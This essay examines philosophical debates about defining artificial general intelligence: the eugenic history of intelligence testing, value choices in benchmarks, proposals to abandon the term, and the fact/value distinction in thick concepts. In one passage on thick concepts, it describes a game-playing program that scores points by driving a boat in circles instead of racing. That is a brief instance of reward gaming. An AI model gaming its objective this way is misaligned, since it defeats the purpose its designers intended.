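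Most of these choices pass Ohnesorge's test, so definitions of AGI can be called value-laden in his sense, but people who choose differently may still have the same values.

### The history of ranking people by intelligence

If "intelligence" is a term of praise, we might expect people to have used it to claim superiority over others. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that they have done so since ancient Greece. Aristotle held that people who possess reason should rule those who lack it, and used this to justify slavery and the rule of men over women. According to Cave, this idea was far from dominant for the next two thousand years, because Christians valued piety more and kings ruled by inheritance. It returned when European colonisers wanted to justify their conquests.

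In 1869 the English scientist Francis Galton tried to show that mental ability is hereditary and determines success in life. He later coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock by breeding. The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test only to find children who needed special education, but American psychologists active in the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking everyone.

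One of these psychologists, Carl Brigham, argued in 1923 that the army results, which Lippmann and Boring also wrote about, showed northern Europeans to be the most intelligent group and black Americans the least. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless. By then, Cave writes, the analysis had helped perpetuate racial segregation and bring in immigration laws that kept many Jews out of the United States as the Nazis were gaining power.

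Cave suggests several ways in which this history may still affect debates about AI:

- People overrate intelligence. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that it had produced everything civilisation has to offer.
- The AI industry's admiration for brilliance may keep out groups whom people wrongly think less brilliant.
- People expect AI to solve problems such as climate change by giving us more control over nature.
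- They worry about lawyers' jobs more than about the poorer people whom AI is more likely to harm.
- They fear that smarter machines will rule them, because men who thought themselves clever have long claimed the right to rule.

These are mostly hypotheses. The one about brilliance has the best support, since an American study found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields that emphasise brilliance, but the finding is only a correlation. Cave grants that the worry about lawyers may be partly justified, and to that extent we don't need history to explain it.

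This history does not refute the concept of intelligence. Galton also introduced correlation to statistics, and people still use it even though he was a eugenicist. Cave says that the history does not discredit all of mental testing, and he doesn't want people to abandon the word "intelligence". But the history supports the claim that calling someone intelligent has often implied that they deserve a higher rank. Some people will probably hear the same implication in the name "AGI".

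### From IQ tests to AI benchmarks

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that values enter AI benchmarks in much the same ways as they enter IQ tests, starting with the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark for English, averages the scores on eight tasks and presents the result as a measure of progress towards general language understanding. Critics complained that the designers of such benchmarks seem to have chosen tasks mainly for convenience. HELM, which Stanford researchers published in 2022, instead covers socially important uses of language models, such as detecting abusive text, and reports several measures of performance. Its designers say openly that their choices reflect social priorities and are incomplete. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li recommend HELM as an example, though it makes comparing models to find the best one harder.

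Researchers also rely on values when they decide what would show that a test is valid. Psychologists defend IQ tests by pointing out that scores predict education, work and health, and they chose these outcomes because people care about them. But whether the scores predict these outcomes is a question of fact. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want values to guide the choice of tasks and standards, but they agree that researchers should then judge the results by the evidence alone. Similarly, a government can decide for reasons of safety or convenience whether drivers must be able to park in a tight space, but an examiner should judge only whether the candidate meets the standard.

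A test can also change people's lives in ways that make it look more accurate than it was. This is an example of path dependence, in which an early choice becomes hard to reverse. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests to separate children into more and less academic streams. Suppose the cut-off for a school with better teachers is 115, and two children score 114 and 116. If the child who gets in later has the better career, the test will seem to have predicted it, although the school may have caused it.

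Something similar may have happened in AI. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve matching sequences, which suits the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask whether this helped transformers displace other designs. They have no evidence of what would have happened without GLUE, and transformers also do well on many tasks that GLUE never covered, so GLUE was probably at most a small part of the cause.

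### Whether the cost of error should affect a definition

These comparisons suggest that values influence definitions and tests, and the argument from inductive risk is meant to show that they should. The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we need stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

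Suppose that accepting a false hypothesis would cost $C_1$, rejecting a true one would cost $C_2$, and the hypothesis has probability $p$. Accepting it has the lower expected cost if

$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

If wrongly accepting the hypothesis is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, we should accept it once its probability is above 50 per cent. If wrongly accepting it is nine times as bad, we should wait until the probability is above 90 per cent.

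In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer had to classify slides of rats' livers, some of which were borderline. Counting the borderline slides as tumours risks needless regulation, while not counting them risks harm to public health.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues adapt the argument to definitions. They say that social and political values should influence which definition of AGI we accept, because a definition could have large social effects. They recognise that a definition may not be a scientific claim, so they discuss the standards of evidence for accepting one.

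The adaptation works only in part, because Rudner's argument applies only to claims that could be false. "This drug is safe" could be false, but a committee's convention that "AGI" means a score of at least 80 on a certain test could not.

Other mistakes are possible, though. The committee could wrongly announce that a system has scored 80. If that would cause a financial panic, the committee should demand strong evidence first, but this affects only how sure it must be and doesn't change the definition. Someone could also wrongly claim that a definition captures what intelligence really is, so the argument applies better to definitions that are not deflationary. A definition might also fail to serve its purpose. If a legislature adopts one because it expects it to cover all the dangerous systems, a mistake could do great harm. The adapted argument probably makes most sense as a point about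 this last kind of mistake.

Even then, Rudner's argument gives values a smaller role than Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want. In his examples, values determine how much evidence we need that a drug is safe, but they are not evidence of its safety. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want values to influence the content of a definition. A more direct argument for this is that a convention affects people, so whoever chooses it should consider how. A parliament choosing between 16 and 18 as the voting age would have to consider fairness even if it knew every effect in advance.

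### Who should make the choices

If values should influence a definition, someone has to decide whose values to use. Alexandrova and Fabian describe three strategies for measuring a thick concept. Researchers can turn it into a technical term with no evaluative meaning, much as Boring wished psychologists had done. They can make the value judgement themselves and defend it. Or they can settle the judgement through a legitimate political process that takes account of the people affected.

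Alexandrova and Fabian accept technical terms in highly theoretical work far from any application, which would presumably include Legg and Hutter's formula. They think researchers can sometimes rely on their own judgement, for instance when a finding would hold on any definition of the concept. But they prefer the political process when research is close to policy, because researchers who use a technical term there avoid their responsibility to prevent foreseeable misuse, and those who rely on their own judgement may impose their values on people who do not share them.

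Alexandrova and Fabian propose a form of cooperation they call co-production. Members of the public contribute their knowledge of what a concept means in their own lives, researchers their knowledge of theories and scales, and policymakers and service providers their knowledge of what works in practice. Alexandrova and Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to develop a concept of "thriving". For AGI, nurses and patients could help say what skill at comforting people consists of, while statisticians worked out how many ratings a reliable score would need.

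Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want wider participation in defining AGI. Most of the people who define it now are technical experts with unusual influence over the technology, while the people AI is more likely to harm have little say. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people debates an issue. They don't want a referendum on every question.

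Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that it is enough for experts to be open about their value choices. They draw on the philosopher Ahmad Elabbar's work on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Developed countries provide 89 per cent of the government reviews of the IPCC's summary for policymakers. Elabbar argues that openness helps people only if they can work out what a different choice would have led to. For example, a report could attribute the emissions from making a steel beam to the country that made it or to the country that bought it. An official in the exporting country may know which rule the report used but lack the data and expertise to calculate the alternative.

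Elabbar's point applies to some choices about AGI more than others, because openness helps people challenge the weights in a definition much more than it helps them challenge what the definition omits. Hendrycks and colleagues publish GPT-5's score in each domain, so readers who think speed is irrelevant can leave it out, which raises the total from 57 to 60 per cent. But readers who think AGI should include the ability to comfort the bereaved can't recalculate the total, because nobody has tested that ability.

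Participation also requires deciding who takes part. Ohnesorge describes a disagreement among philosophers about this. Some would consult the users and subjects of a measure, while others, such as Andrew Schroeder, would follow the values of the wider public. Schroeder worries that adapting science to the values of particular groups could damage public trust in it. Consulting only the people affected by AGI would exclude hardly anyone, because AGI's advocates expect it to affect almost everyone. Any panel would have to be a small sample, and its membership could decide the result. A panel with many illustrators might give drawing a large weight, while one with many people who can't afford a lawyer might care more about legal advice. Choosing members by lot would avoid favouring any group in advance, but the panel would still have to judge what matters.

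Ohnesorge's own objection is that a measure designed around people's values may never become a precise quantity. His example is the measurement of earthquakes. Early scales ranked an earthquake's intensity at a given place by effects that residents cared about and could check. The Rossi-Forel scale, for example, had ten levels, and its signs included "general panic". These scales helped scientists map dangerous areas, but nobody could show that the step from level 3 to 5 was the same size as the step from 7 to 9. In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake a single number, and a later scale tied that number to the physics of the fault. To develop these scales, seismologists had to change what they meant by the size of an earthquake, and the new numbers were of little use to residents who wanted to know whether their street was safe.

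This single case from physics doesn't show how often precision and public values conflict. It also matters only to people who want equal steps on a scale to represent equal amounts, which levels and profiles of AGI don't require. But someone who says that GPT-5 is 30 points closer to AGI than GPT-4 does need equal steps, and would have to show that a point in one domain is worth as much as a point in another. Seismologists ended up using both kinds of scale. In this century they revived intensity scales based on residents' reports because they needed them to reduce the risks from future earthquakes.

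## The view that the search for one definition should be given up

Some people think AI researchers should stop looking for one right definition of AGI, just as seismologists manage with several earthquake scales. Some of them would stop treating AGI as the goal of the field. Others would replace the term with a better one, and others would keep it for casual conversation but base every decision on something more specific. Someone could accept all of these proposals, but an argument for one often gives little support to the others.

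### Dropping AGI as the field's goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and 15 other researchers describe six "traps" that make it hard to choose good research goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

They call one trap the illusion of consensus, in which people who share a word assume that they share a goal. Suppose a ministry and a software company jointly fund "AGI research". The ministry wants a system that can tutor any child, and the company wants one that can replace its clerks. They may not notice the difference until they have spent the money.

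The trap most relevant to definitions is presuming value-neutrality, or presenting a goal as purely technical when it depends on political, social or ethical choices. The 16 researchers count Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. They also criticise two psychologists who argued that human intelligence should be defined purely statistically because cultural definitions vary. Adopting such a definition to avoid taking one culture's side is still a decision to leave out the things cultures disagree about.

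The other four traps are:

- Bad science. If nobody has said exactly what a claim about AGI means, almost any experiment can seem to support it.
- The goal lottery. A goal can become popular through luck or money, without much scientific or social merit. The race for top benchmark scores is one example.
- Generality debt. Developers can put off deciding what a tool is for by calling it general. The researchers list eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including the variety of tasks and whether the system has seen the data before.
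- Exclusion. The people a technology affects, experts from other disciplines and researchers without a large company's computing power have little say in its goals.

The 16 researchers recommend that the field state its goals much more specifically, pursue many of them at once, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. If people still want one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, but more obviously about values.

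They make a stronger case that these problems exist than that AGI makes them worse. One of their own examples of a goal lottery is the period when the AI industry bet heavily on expert systems and researchers neglected deep learning, the approach behind today's models. Expert systems were programs for specialised fields, so specific goals evidently don't protect researchers from following a fashion. Having many goals might have helped more.

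They also consider the objection that a better definition could avoid the traps. They grant that Morris and colleagues arguably reduced the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and they can't rule out further improvements. But they argue that people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them, a problem Boring also faced.

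These are good reasons not to organise a whole field around AGI, but weaker reasons not to define it. People can define AGI without pursuing it, and a committee that published and defended its weights would not be assuming they were neutral.

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term helps technology companies attract investment and avoid accountability, and that its definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. This may well be true of some definitions, but a definition that serves its author's interests can still be clear. If a company defined AGI by a test it expected to pass, outsiders could check whether it had passed.

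Having many goals doesn't remove the need to compare them, either. A funder that gives 60 per cent of its computing time to drug discovery, 30 per cent to translation and 10 per cent to care for the elderly has weighted those goals, much as Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their domains. The advantage is that everyone can see that a budget reflects the funder's priorities and isn't a discovery about intelligence.

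### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, still want a single goal for the field but think AGI is the wrong one. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that humans are not general. In their view, evolution made us good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and we overlook the others because we can't do them. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, but he is good at chess only by human standards, because computers play far better.

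They propose three criteria for a useful definition. The goal must be feasible, the definition must be internally consistent (if it claims to be general, it must really be general), and there must be a clear way to assess progress. In their view the existing definitions all fail:

- They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment.
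- They call the definitions by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, because both take human abilities as the model of generality.
- They list OpenAI's phrase twice. In one entry it is inconsistent because paid work is only some of what there is to do, and in the other nobody can assess it because the set of tasks keeps growing.

The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". A general store doesn't sell everything, and nobody thinks its name is a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it names the goal of a field, because people who think humans are general may try only to imitate them. This is a reason to change the name, but the Hendrycks score would be just as informative under another name.

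Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The two sides don't seem to disagree much about what people can do in practice.

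The charge of infeasibility is also weaker than it looks. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. That follows if the shares are equal, but a system could spend half its energy on one task, a quarter on the next, and keep halving the share for each task after that. The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula shrink in a similar way as environments become more complex, so an agent doesn't need to be strong in all of them to score well. A scale can also be useful even if nobody can reach its end. Physicists, for example, measure temperature from absolute zero, although they can't cool anything that far.

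Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human range "that have utility". They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills.

They admit that they have not defined utility. They included the word to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks, mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions, and leave the choice to others because it makes little difference to their argument. But the choice would matter a lot to anyone using the measure. Suppose system A learns bookkeeping in 2 days and portrait painting in 30, while system B needs 10 days for each. If the skills count equally, B is faster, averaging 10 days against 16. If bookkeeping gets 90 per cent of the weight, A is faster,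 averaging 4.8 days against 10.

Measuring speed also requires judging quality. "Any task humans can do" includes writing poems and comforting the bereaved, and timing how long a system takes to exceed humans at these requires judges who can tell when it has. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure speed because, they say, testing skills one by one would be endless. But a tester still has to choose some skills to time and decide what counts as having learned each one.

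SAI therefore moves the value choices to the question of which tasks matter. This is some improvement, because people are less likely to mistake "Which tasks matter?" for a purely technical question than "What is intelligence?"

### "Powerful AI"

Another way to replace the term is to describe the system one has in mind. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he dislikes the term AGI, and he used "powerful AI" instead. He was describing how AI might improve the world over five to ten years, and he needed to say what kind of system would mark the start of that period.

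Amodei's description includes proving unsolved theorems, writing "extremely good novels", acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. Public Knowledge Project's *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* summarizes his 2026 essay as listing five properties: being smarter than top humans in most domains, acting alone over long periods, using digital tools, coordinating many copies of itself, and working much faster than people. He compares the result to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields.

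A description like this involves no claim about what intelligence really is, and readers can see roughly what Amodei means. It is less useful as a threshold, because it is unclear whether a system that proved the theorems but wrote dull novels would meet it. The novels hardly matter for predictions about curing diseases, but they would matter to someone who wanted a definition of AGI to include artistic merit.

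The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different problem in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil. They say Amodei mixes capability, which belongs to the system, with power, which depends on what people let it do. If one company let a system order chemicals and another did not, two copies of the same system might get different verdicts. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by judging what a system could do, whether or not anyone had deployed it.

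Amodei has also described powerful AI in economic terms. In 2026, Lockwood quoted him as saying it would be "enough to do most or all jobs". This is close to the OpenAI definition that many people wanted to move away from.

### Doubts among company leaders

Other company leaders have expressed doubts about the term while continuing to use it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He said OpenAI's five-level scale gave a more specific idea of progress than asking whether a system is AGI, and that some people would apply the term to each level. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in the same month he was confident about building AGI.

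At a conference that June he said that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter" and that the same person often defines it in different ways, according to AI Magazine (2025). By August he called it "not a super useful term" in a CNBC interview, which Newsio (2025) republished. He thinks the rate of progress matters much more than the year in which someone declares that AGI has been achieved.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called such milestones "kind of senseless" in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. He would rather ask whether AI is doing useful work and "generating profitable tokens", the units of text that AI models produce. This measure suits Nvidia, whose chips are used to produce tokens, and TechRadar points out that scams are profitable too.

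These doubts have not much changed how the companies talk about AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there". In September, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* described OpenAI as saying that AGI may have arrived, or may be about to, with its new model Astra. Milan, in *AGI considered harmful*, had noticed a wider habit of saying that AGI is poorly specified and then discussing when it will arrive.

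The leaders may be right about the term, but they are not neutral. A company that has promised AGI can benefit from a vague definition if it wants to claim success, and from dismissing the question if it is behind schedule.

### Keeping the word for loose talk

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes the best case for basing decisions on something more specific, although she also thinks it is time to drop the word from most conversations. Her *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* (2026) compares AGI to a cloud of many related ideas. When AI systems were far from all of these ideas, the term was useful for distinguishing future systems from narrow ones such as spam filters. Systems now satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others, so one listener may take the term to mean an existing chatbot with tools, and another a machine that could run civilisation.

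People who expect a dramatic change should, she thinks, name the specific event that would cause it. She suggests four:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could lead to very rapid further progress.
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause huge and permanent job losses.
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips, and so could do without them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

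In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, likewise called for clearer milestones after a claim that the model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition.

Toner accepts some vague language. She sees no harm in a phrase like "AGI-pilled", which describes someone who expects AI to become very good very soon. In the first post on her Substack, she preferred "human-level AI" to AGI because it sounds vaguer, which makes people more likely to ask what it means.

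Narayanan and Kapoor support a similar conclusion by dividing definitions of AGI into three kinds. Some depend on a system's impact, as OpenAI's does, but laboratory tests can't measure that impact because it also depends on how businesses and laws adapt. Some depend on humanlike inner workings, which are hard to observe. The rest depend on behaviour in tests, and developers can improve test scores without making a system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

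### Whether a vague destination is enough

The main reply to Toner is that a goal can be vague and still guide people well. Someone driving from Chicago to the San Francisco Bay Area can head west for most of the trip before it matters whether she is going to Oakland or San Jose.

Toner could accept all of this, since she also thinks the term worked well when AI systems were far from AGI. Her argument depends on how close they are now. She notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. We should expect this disagreement if systems had come close enough to AGI for the differences between people's definitions to matter.

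The comparison also assumes that different goals for AGI require roughly the same early work. Joscha Bach, an early promoter of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn much better. A developer with that goal would have to take a different path early on from one who wanted to automate office work, since the first might look for new methods of learning while the second might collect more examples of office work.

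Laws and contracts are a harder case for those who would give up defining AGI, because a court can't enforce a term that names only a general direction. If a contract attaches consequences to a declaration of AGI, those consequences apply regardless of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the concept. New laws and contracts could avoid the term. For example, a legislature worried about pandemics could set a threshold for dangerous biological skills. But OpenAI has already promised to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and without a definition of AGI, nobody can tell when OpenAI has to keep that promise.

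### The same demands on every replacement

Specific measures also need definitions, and some are imprecise. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists events that forecasters could use instead of AGI. One is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is fairly clear, but according to the post it will come after the events that deserve attention. Another is the day when people trying to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to do so. This is closer to what they care about, but it may happen gradually rather than on a single day.

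Toner's milestones also differ in how well they meet the three demands. Whether an AI system needs people to supply its energy and chips is mostly a factual question, and engineers could probably agree on the answer. People ask it because they care whether machines could do without us, but this doesn't affect the answer. "As adaptable as humans" leaves open which tasks and which humans, so it has many of the same problems as the term "AGI". Whether a system deserves moral consideration is openly a question about values, and nobody has an accepted test for it.

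A narrower purpose makes some choices easier. An official who wants to prevent biological weapons can justify testing biochemistry and ignoring poetry without claiming that poetry is worthless or unrelated to intelligence, so people who disagree about art could accept her test.

If specific measures replaced a general definition, wider values that no decision depends on might be neglected. A hospital choosing a system to talk to bereaved families would have a reason to pay for a careful test of tact. But hardly anyone has to make a decision that depends on whether AI systems can write good novels, so perhaps nobody would test this properly.

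## Whether a definition guided by values is itself a value judgement

A hospital that paid for a careful test of tact would do so because it values tact, but that doesn't obviously make the results value judgements. Doctors take temperatures because they care about their patients, and a temperature is still a fact. Philosophers disagree about how far this comparison goes. Some think that values can guide the person who writes a definition without becoming part of it, so that people with quite different values can use it. Others think that certain concepts, including intelligence, describe and evaluate at once, and that nobody can separate the two. Part of the disagreement arises because people mean several things by "value-laden".

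### Four senses of "value-laden"

Suppose a city council defines an affordable home as one whose rent is no more than 30 per cent of the median local income. Its definition could be value-laden in any of four senses:

- Motive. Values are the reason for choosing the definition. The council wants poorer people to be able to stay in the city.
- Contents. Values fix what the definition requires, which for AGI means its tasks, weights or threshold. The council chose 30 per cent because it thinks people ought to have the rest of their income for other things.
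- Wording. The terms praise or condemn. "Affordable" is mildly approving, though "rent" and "median income" are not.
- Application. Whoever applies the definition has to evaluate something. A clerk can apply the 30 per cent rule by dividing two numbers, but if the council had written "a home at a decent rent", the clerk would have to decide what is decent.

The difference between a definition's contents and its application matters most for AGI. Whoever writes a definition makes the value judgements in its contents once, but everyone who uses it has to make further value judgements to apply it, and users may make these differently.

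Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim that every definition of AGI assumes that certain goals are worth pursuing or that certain people's values matter. This claim is about the motives behind a definition and its contents, so it could be true even of a definition that anyone can apply by timing a task.

### Four definitions compared

| Definition of AGI | Motive | Contents | Wording | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
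| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | to say what should benefit humanity | only paid work counts | "valuable", limited by "economically" | easy for countable output, harder where quality is in dispute |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | to stop the criteria from shifting | ten domains with equal weights | "well-educated" | mostly marking answers |
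| Chollet: acquires skills efficiently | to reward learning over stored skill | a choice of tasks and a weight for each | "skill", "efficiency" | little, once someone has fixed the tasks and weights |
| Performs tasks people value | to cover more than paid work | whatever people value | "value" | depends on who decides what is valuable |

Values motivate all four, but this does little harm. A locksmith may want a definition of a secure lock so that he can sell secure locks, and a burglar so that he knows which houses to avoid, but both can use the same definition.

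The contents of these definitions are value-laden too. OpenAI's phrase leaves out unpaid work and leaves "most" undefined. Suppose an economy has 60 jobs that pay $20,000 and 40 that pay $100,000, and a system outperforms people in all the well-paid jobs and none of the others. It outperforms people in 40 per cent of the jobs, but in 77 per cent of the work if we measure work by pay. Measuring by pay makes each well-paid job count five times as much as each low-paid one, and deciding whether it should is a value judgement.

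Wording that sounds evaluative does not always make a definition a value judgement. An economist can call a lobbyist's work "economically valuable" without thinking that lobbying does anyone any good. "Well-educated" is more evaluative, because people disagree about what a good education is. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid most of that disagreement by listing the tasks.

Applying any of the four involves some evaluation. A tester can count the parcels that a warehouse system packs, but to find out whether a system outperforms film directors, someone has to judge films or accept ticket sales as a substitute. "Performs tasks people value" can require the user to decide which tasks are valuable and then whether the system did them well. A survey could settle which tasks people value, but not whether a particular eulogy was any good.

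### Nagel's case for separation

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the best-known argument that description can be separated from evaluation. He made it in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), in reply to the political philosopher Leo Strauss. Strauss had argued that if social scientists had to avoid value judgements, they could describe what happened in a concentration camp but could not call it cruel. Any reader would see the cruelty, he argued, so the supposedly factual report would read as bitter satire.

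Nagel replied that "value judgement" has two meanings. His example was anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells that makes an animal less able to keep its temperature constant. When a physiologist compares the evidence with a standard and concludes that a dog is anaemic, she makes what Nagel called a characterizing judgement. If she adds that anaemia is undesirable, she makes an appraising judgement, which expresses approval or disapproval.

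Someone can call a dog anaemic without having a view on whether that is bad, but she can't consistently regret that the dog is anaemic unless she accepts that it is. She must also be able to establish that it is anaemic independently of her regret.

Nagel granted that people who call an act "cruel" or "mercenary" usually mean to condemn it as well as describe it, and that separating the two judgements is often difficult and inconvenient. He added that physicists do the same when they call a pump inefficient or a chronometer inaccurate. But he held that the judgements can be separated in principle. He also pointed out that the "normal" number of red blood cells is vague, since it varies with age and altitude. Vagueness and evaluation are different problems, although critics of AGI definitions sometimes confuse them.

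On Nagel's view, "this system comforts bereaved people better than the median adult does" can be a characterizing judgement. Someone horrified by the idea of machines comforting the bereaved could accept the judgement.

His example is a favourable one, though, because anaemia can be measured with a blood test and comfort has no comparable test. Doctors usually diagnose anaemia in a man if he has less than 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood. People chose that threshold because they care about health, so the contents of the definition are value-laden, but a machine can apply it.

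### Choosing an exact concept for a purpose

Carnap's idea of explication, replacing a vague concept with an exact one that suits a purpose, helps explain how a definition can be guided by values and still have neutral content. One of his examples was the word "fish", which people once used for anything that lived in the water and swam, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because they could discover more general truths about the remaining animals. They chose the new concept for a purpose, but the statement "a whale is not a fish" isn't a value judgement.

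Carnap thought we can ask whether an explication is satisfactory, but that it makes little sense to ask whether it is true. This allows values to influence which concept people choose, but someone who dislikes the choice can still use the concept correctly.

The comparison with zoology is imperfect because nearly all zoologists wanted the same thing, whereas an investor, a regulator and a psychologist want different things from a definition of AGI. A concept that satisfies one of them may be useless to another. Aguilera Briones accepts that his criteria for judging definitions are not neutral either, since they rest on a view about what public decisions require. He proposes applying the same criteria to every definition and letting people dispute them.

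### "People value this" as a report

The argument for separation works best for a definition that mentions values without endorsing any. A committee that includes tasks "people value" may only be reporting what other people care about, as a pollster does.

People disagree about which abilities are valuable. Suppose a committee asks 1,000 people whether comforting the bereaved is a valuable ability that a test of AGI should include, and 550 say yes. The test would include it under a simple-majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* raises this objection to definitions of well-being that follow the community's views, and argues that any way of resolving the community's disagreement is itself normative.

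Peters (2020) defends Nagel's side in *Values in science*. He replies that researchers could adopt the majority's view or state how many people hold each view, and that their own values would not enter the research through the definition in either case.

Peters's second suggestion is more defensible than the first. A committee that follows the majority has decided that majorities should settle the question, and the minority may not agree. If the committee instead reports that a system meets the definition favoured by 45 per cent of people and fails the one favoured by 55 per cent, it takes no side between them, though it still chose whom to ask. But it also doesn't say whether the system is an AGI. Someone who wants a single verdict has to add a rule for reaching it, and the choice of rule is part of the definition's contents.

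### Why some philosophers think separation is impossible

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made "thick concept" a standard term in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples included treachery, brutality and courage. The facts limit how we can apply such concepts, but applying one usually gives somebody a reason to act.

Williams doubted that we could split a thick concept into a description and an attitude. If we could, someone with no feeling for the point of the concept could learn the description and pick out new cases as well as anyone else. "Tactless", for example, might cover asking a widow about her insurance, praising a rival's cooking, and saying nothing when a friend announces her engagement. A person who saw no point in sparing people's feelings would find it hard to guess what else counts as tactless.

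Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, made a similar case about the word "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). He argued that its descriptive part isn't simply "causing deep suffering". Surgeons caused deep suffering before there were anaesthetics, and they weren't cruel for that reason. And a person who deliberately leads a gifted child into bad habits, so that she never develops her talent, may be very cruel even if the child never suffers in any obvious way. Putnam also noted that a historian can explain a rebellion by citing a king's cruelty. "Cruel" seems to describe a fact there while still criticising the king. Putnam accepted that we can distinguish facts from values for some purposes, but he denied that every statement must be one or the other.

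Intelligence may be just as hard to split into description and evaluation. According to Elizabeth Anderson's *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence in Scientific Inquiry* (2002), only people's interests or values unite the things that a thick concept covers. If Anderson is right, we can't use a list of intelligent acts to classify new kinds of cases, and AI produces many of them. For example, a program asked to win a boat race in a video game might discover that it can collect more points by driving in circles. A person who values ingenuity may find this clever, while a person who values understanding what was asked may find it stupid, and they could not settle their disagreement by observing the boat further.

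These arguments are good reasons to doubt that anyone can completely describe intelligence in neutral terms. But they don't show that people who apply a thick concept must share the values behind it. Williams himself thought a perceptive outsider could understand and predict how a community uses such a concept without adopting its values, provided he could imagine what mattered to its members. An anthropologist can report that an act was treachery by the standards of the people she lives with. Similarly, a tester could learn which replies a community finds tactful and apply its standard accurately, while privately thinking that people should be less sensitive.

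The arguments also have little force against explication. Someone who explicates "intelligence" doesn't have to keep everything the old word covered. She can stipulate that scoring points counts as success, even if the boat goes in circles. But the more such stipulations she makes, the less her concept resembles the one people were asking about.

### Whether the praise is part of the meaning

In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen accepts that thick words usually convey evaluations, but argues that these typically arise from how speakers use the words and what they take for granted rather than from the words' meanings.

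He explains why with the word "lewd". A person who sees nothing wrong with open displays of sexuality won't want to call a cabaret show lewd. But she won't be happy to say "the show wasn't lewd" either, because that still suggests that something would be wrong with a lewd show. If disapproval were simply part of what "the show was lewd" asserts, denying the sentence should remove it.

"Intelligent" works in much the same way. Someone who says "she is intelligent" or "she isn't intelligent" takes for granted that intelligence is good to have, which is why the second is an insult. A speaker can also withdraw the praise without contradiction, as in "The forger was highly intelligent, which is why he ruined so many people."

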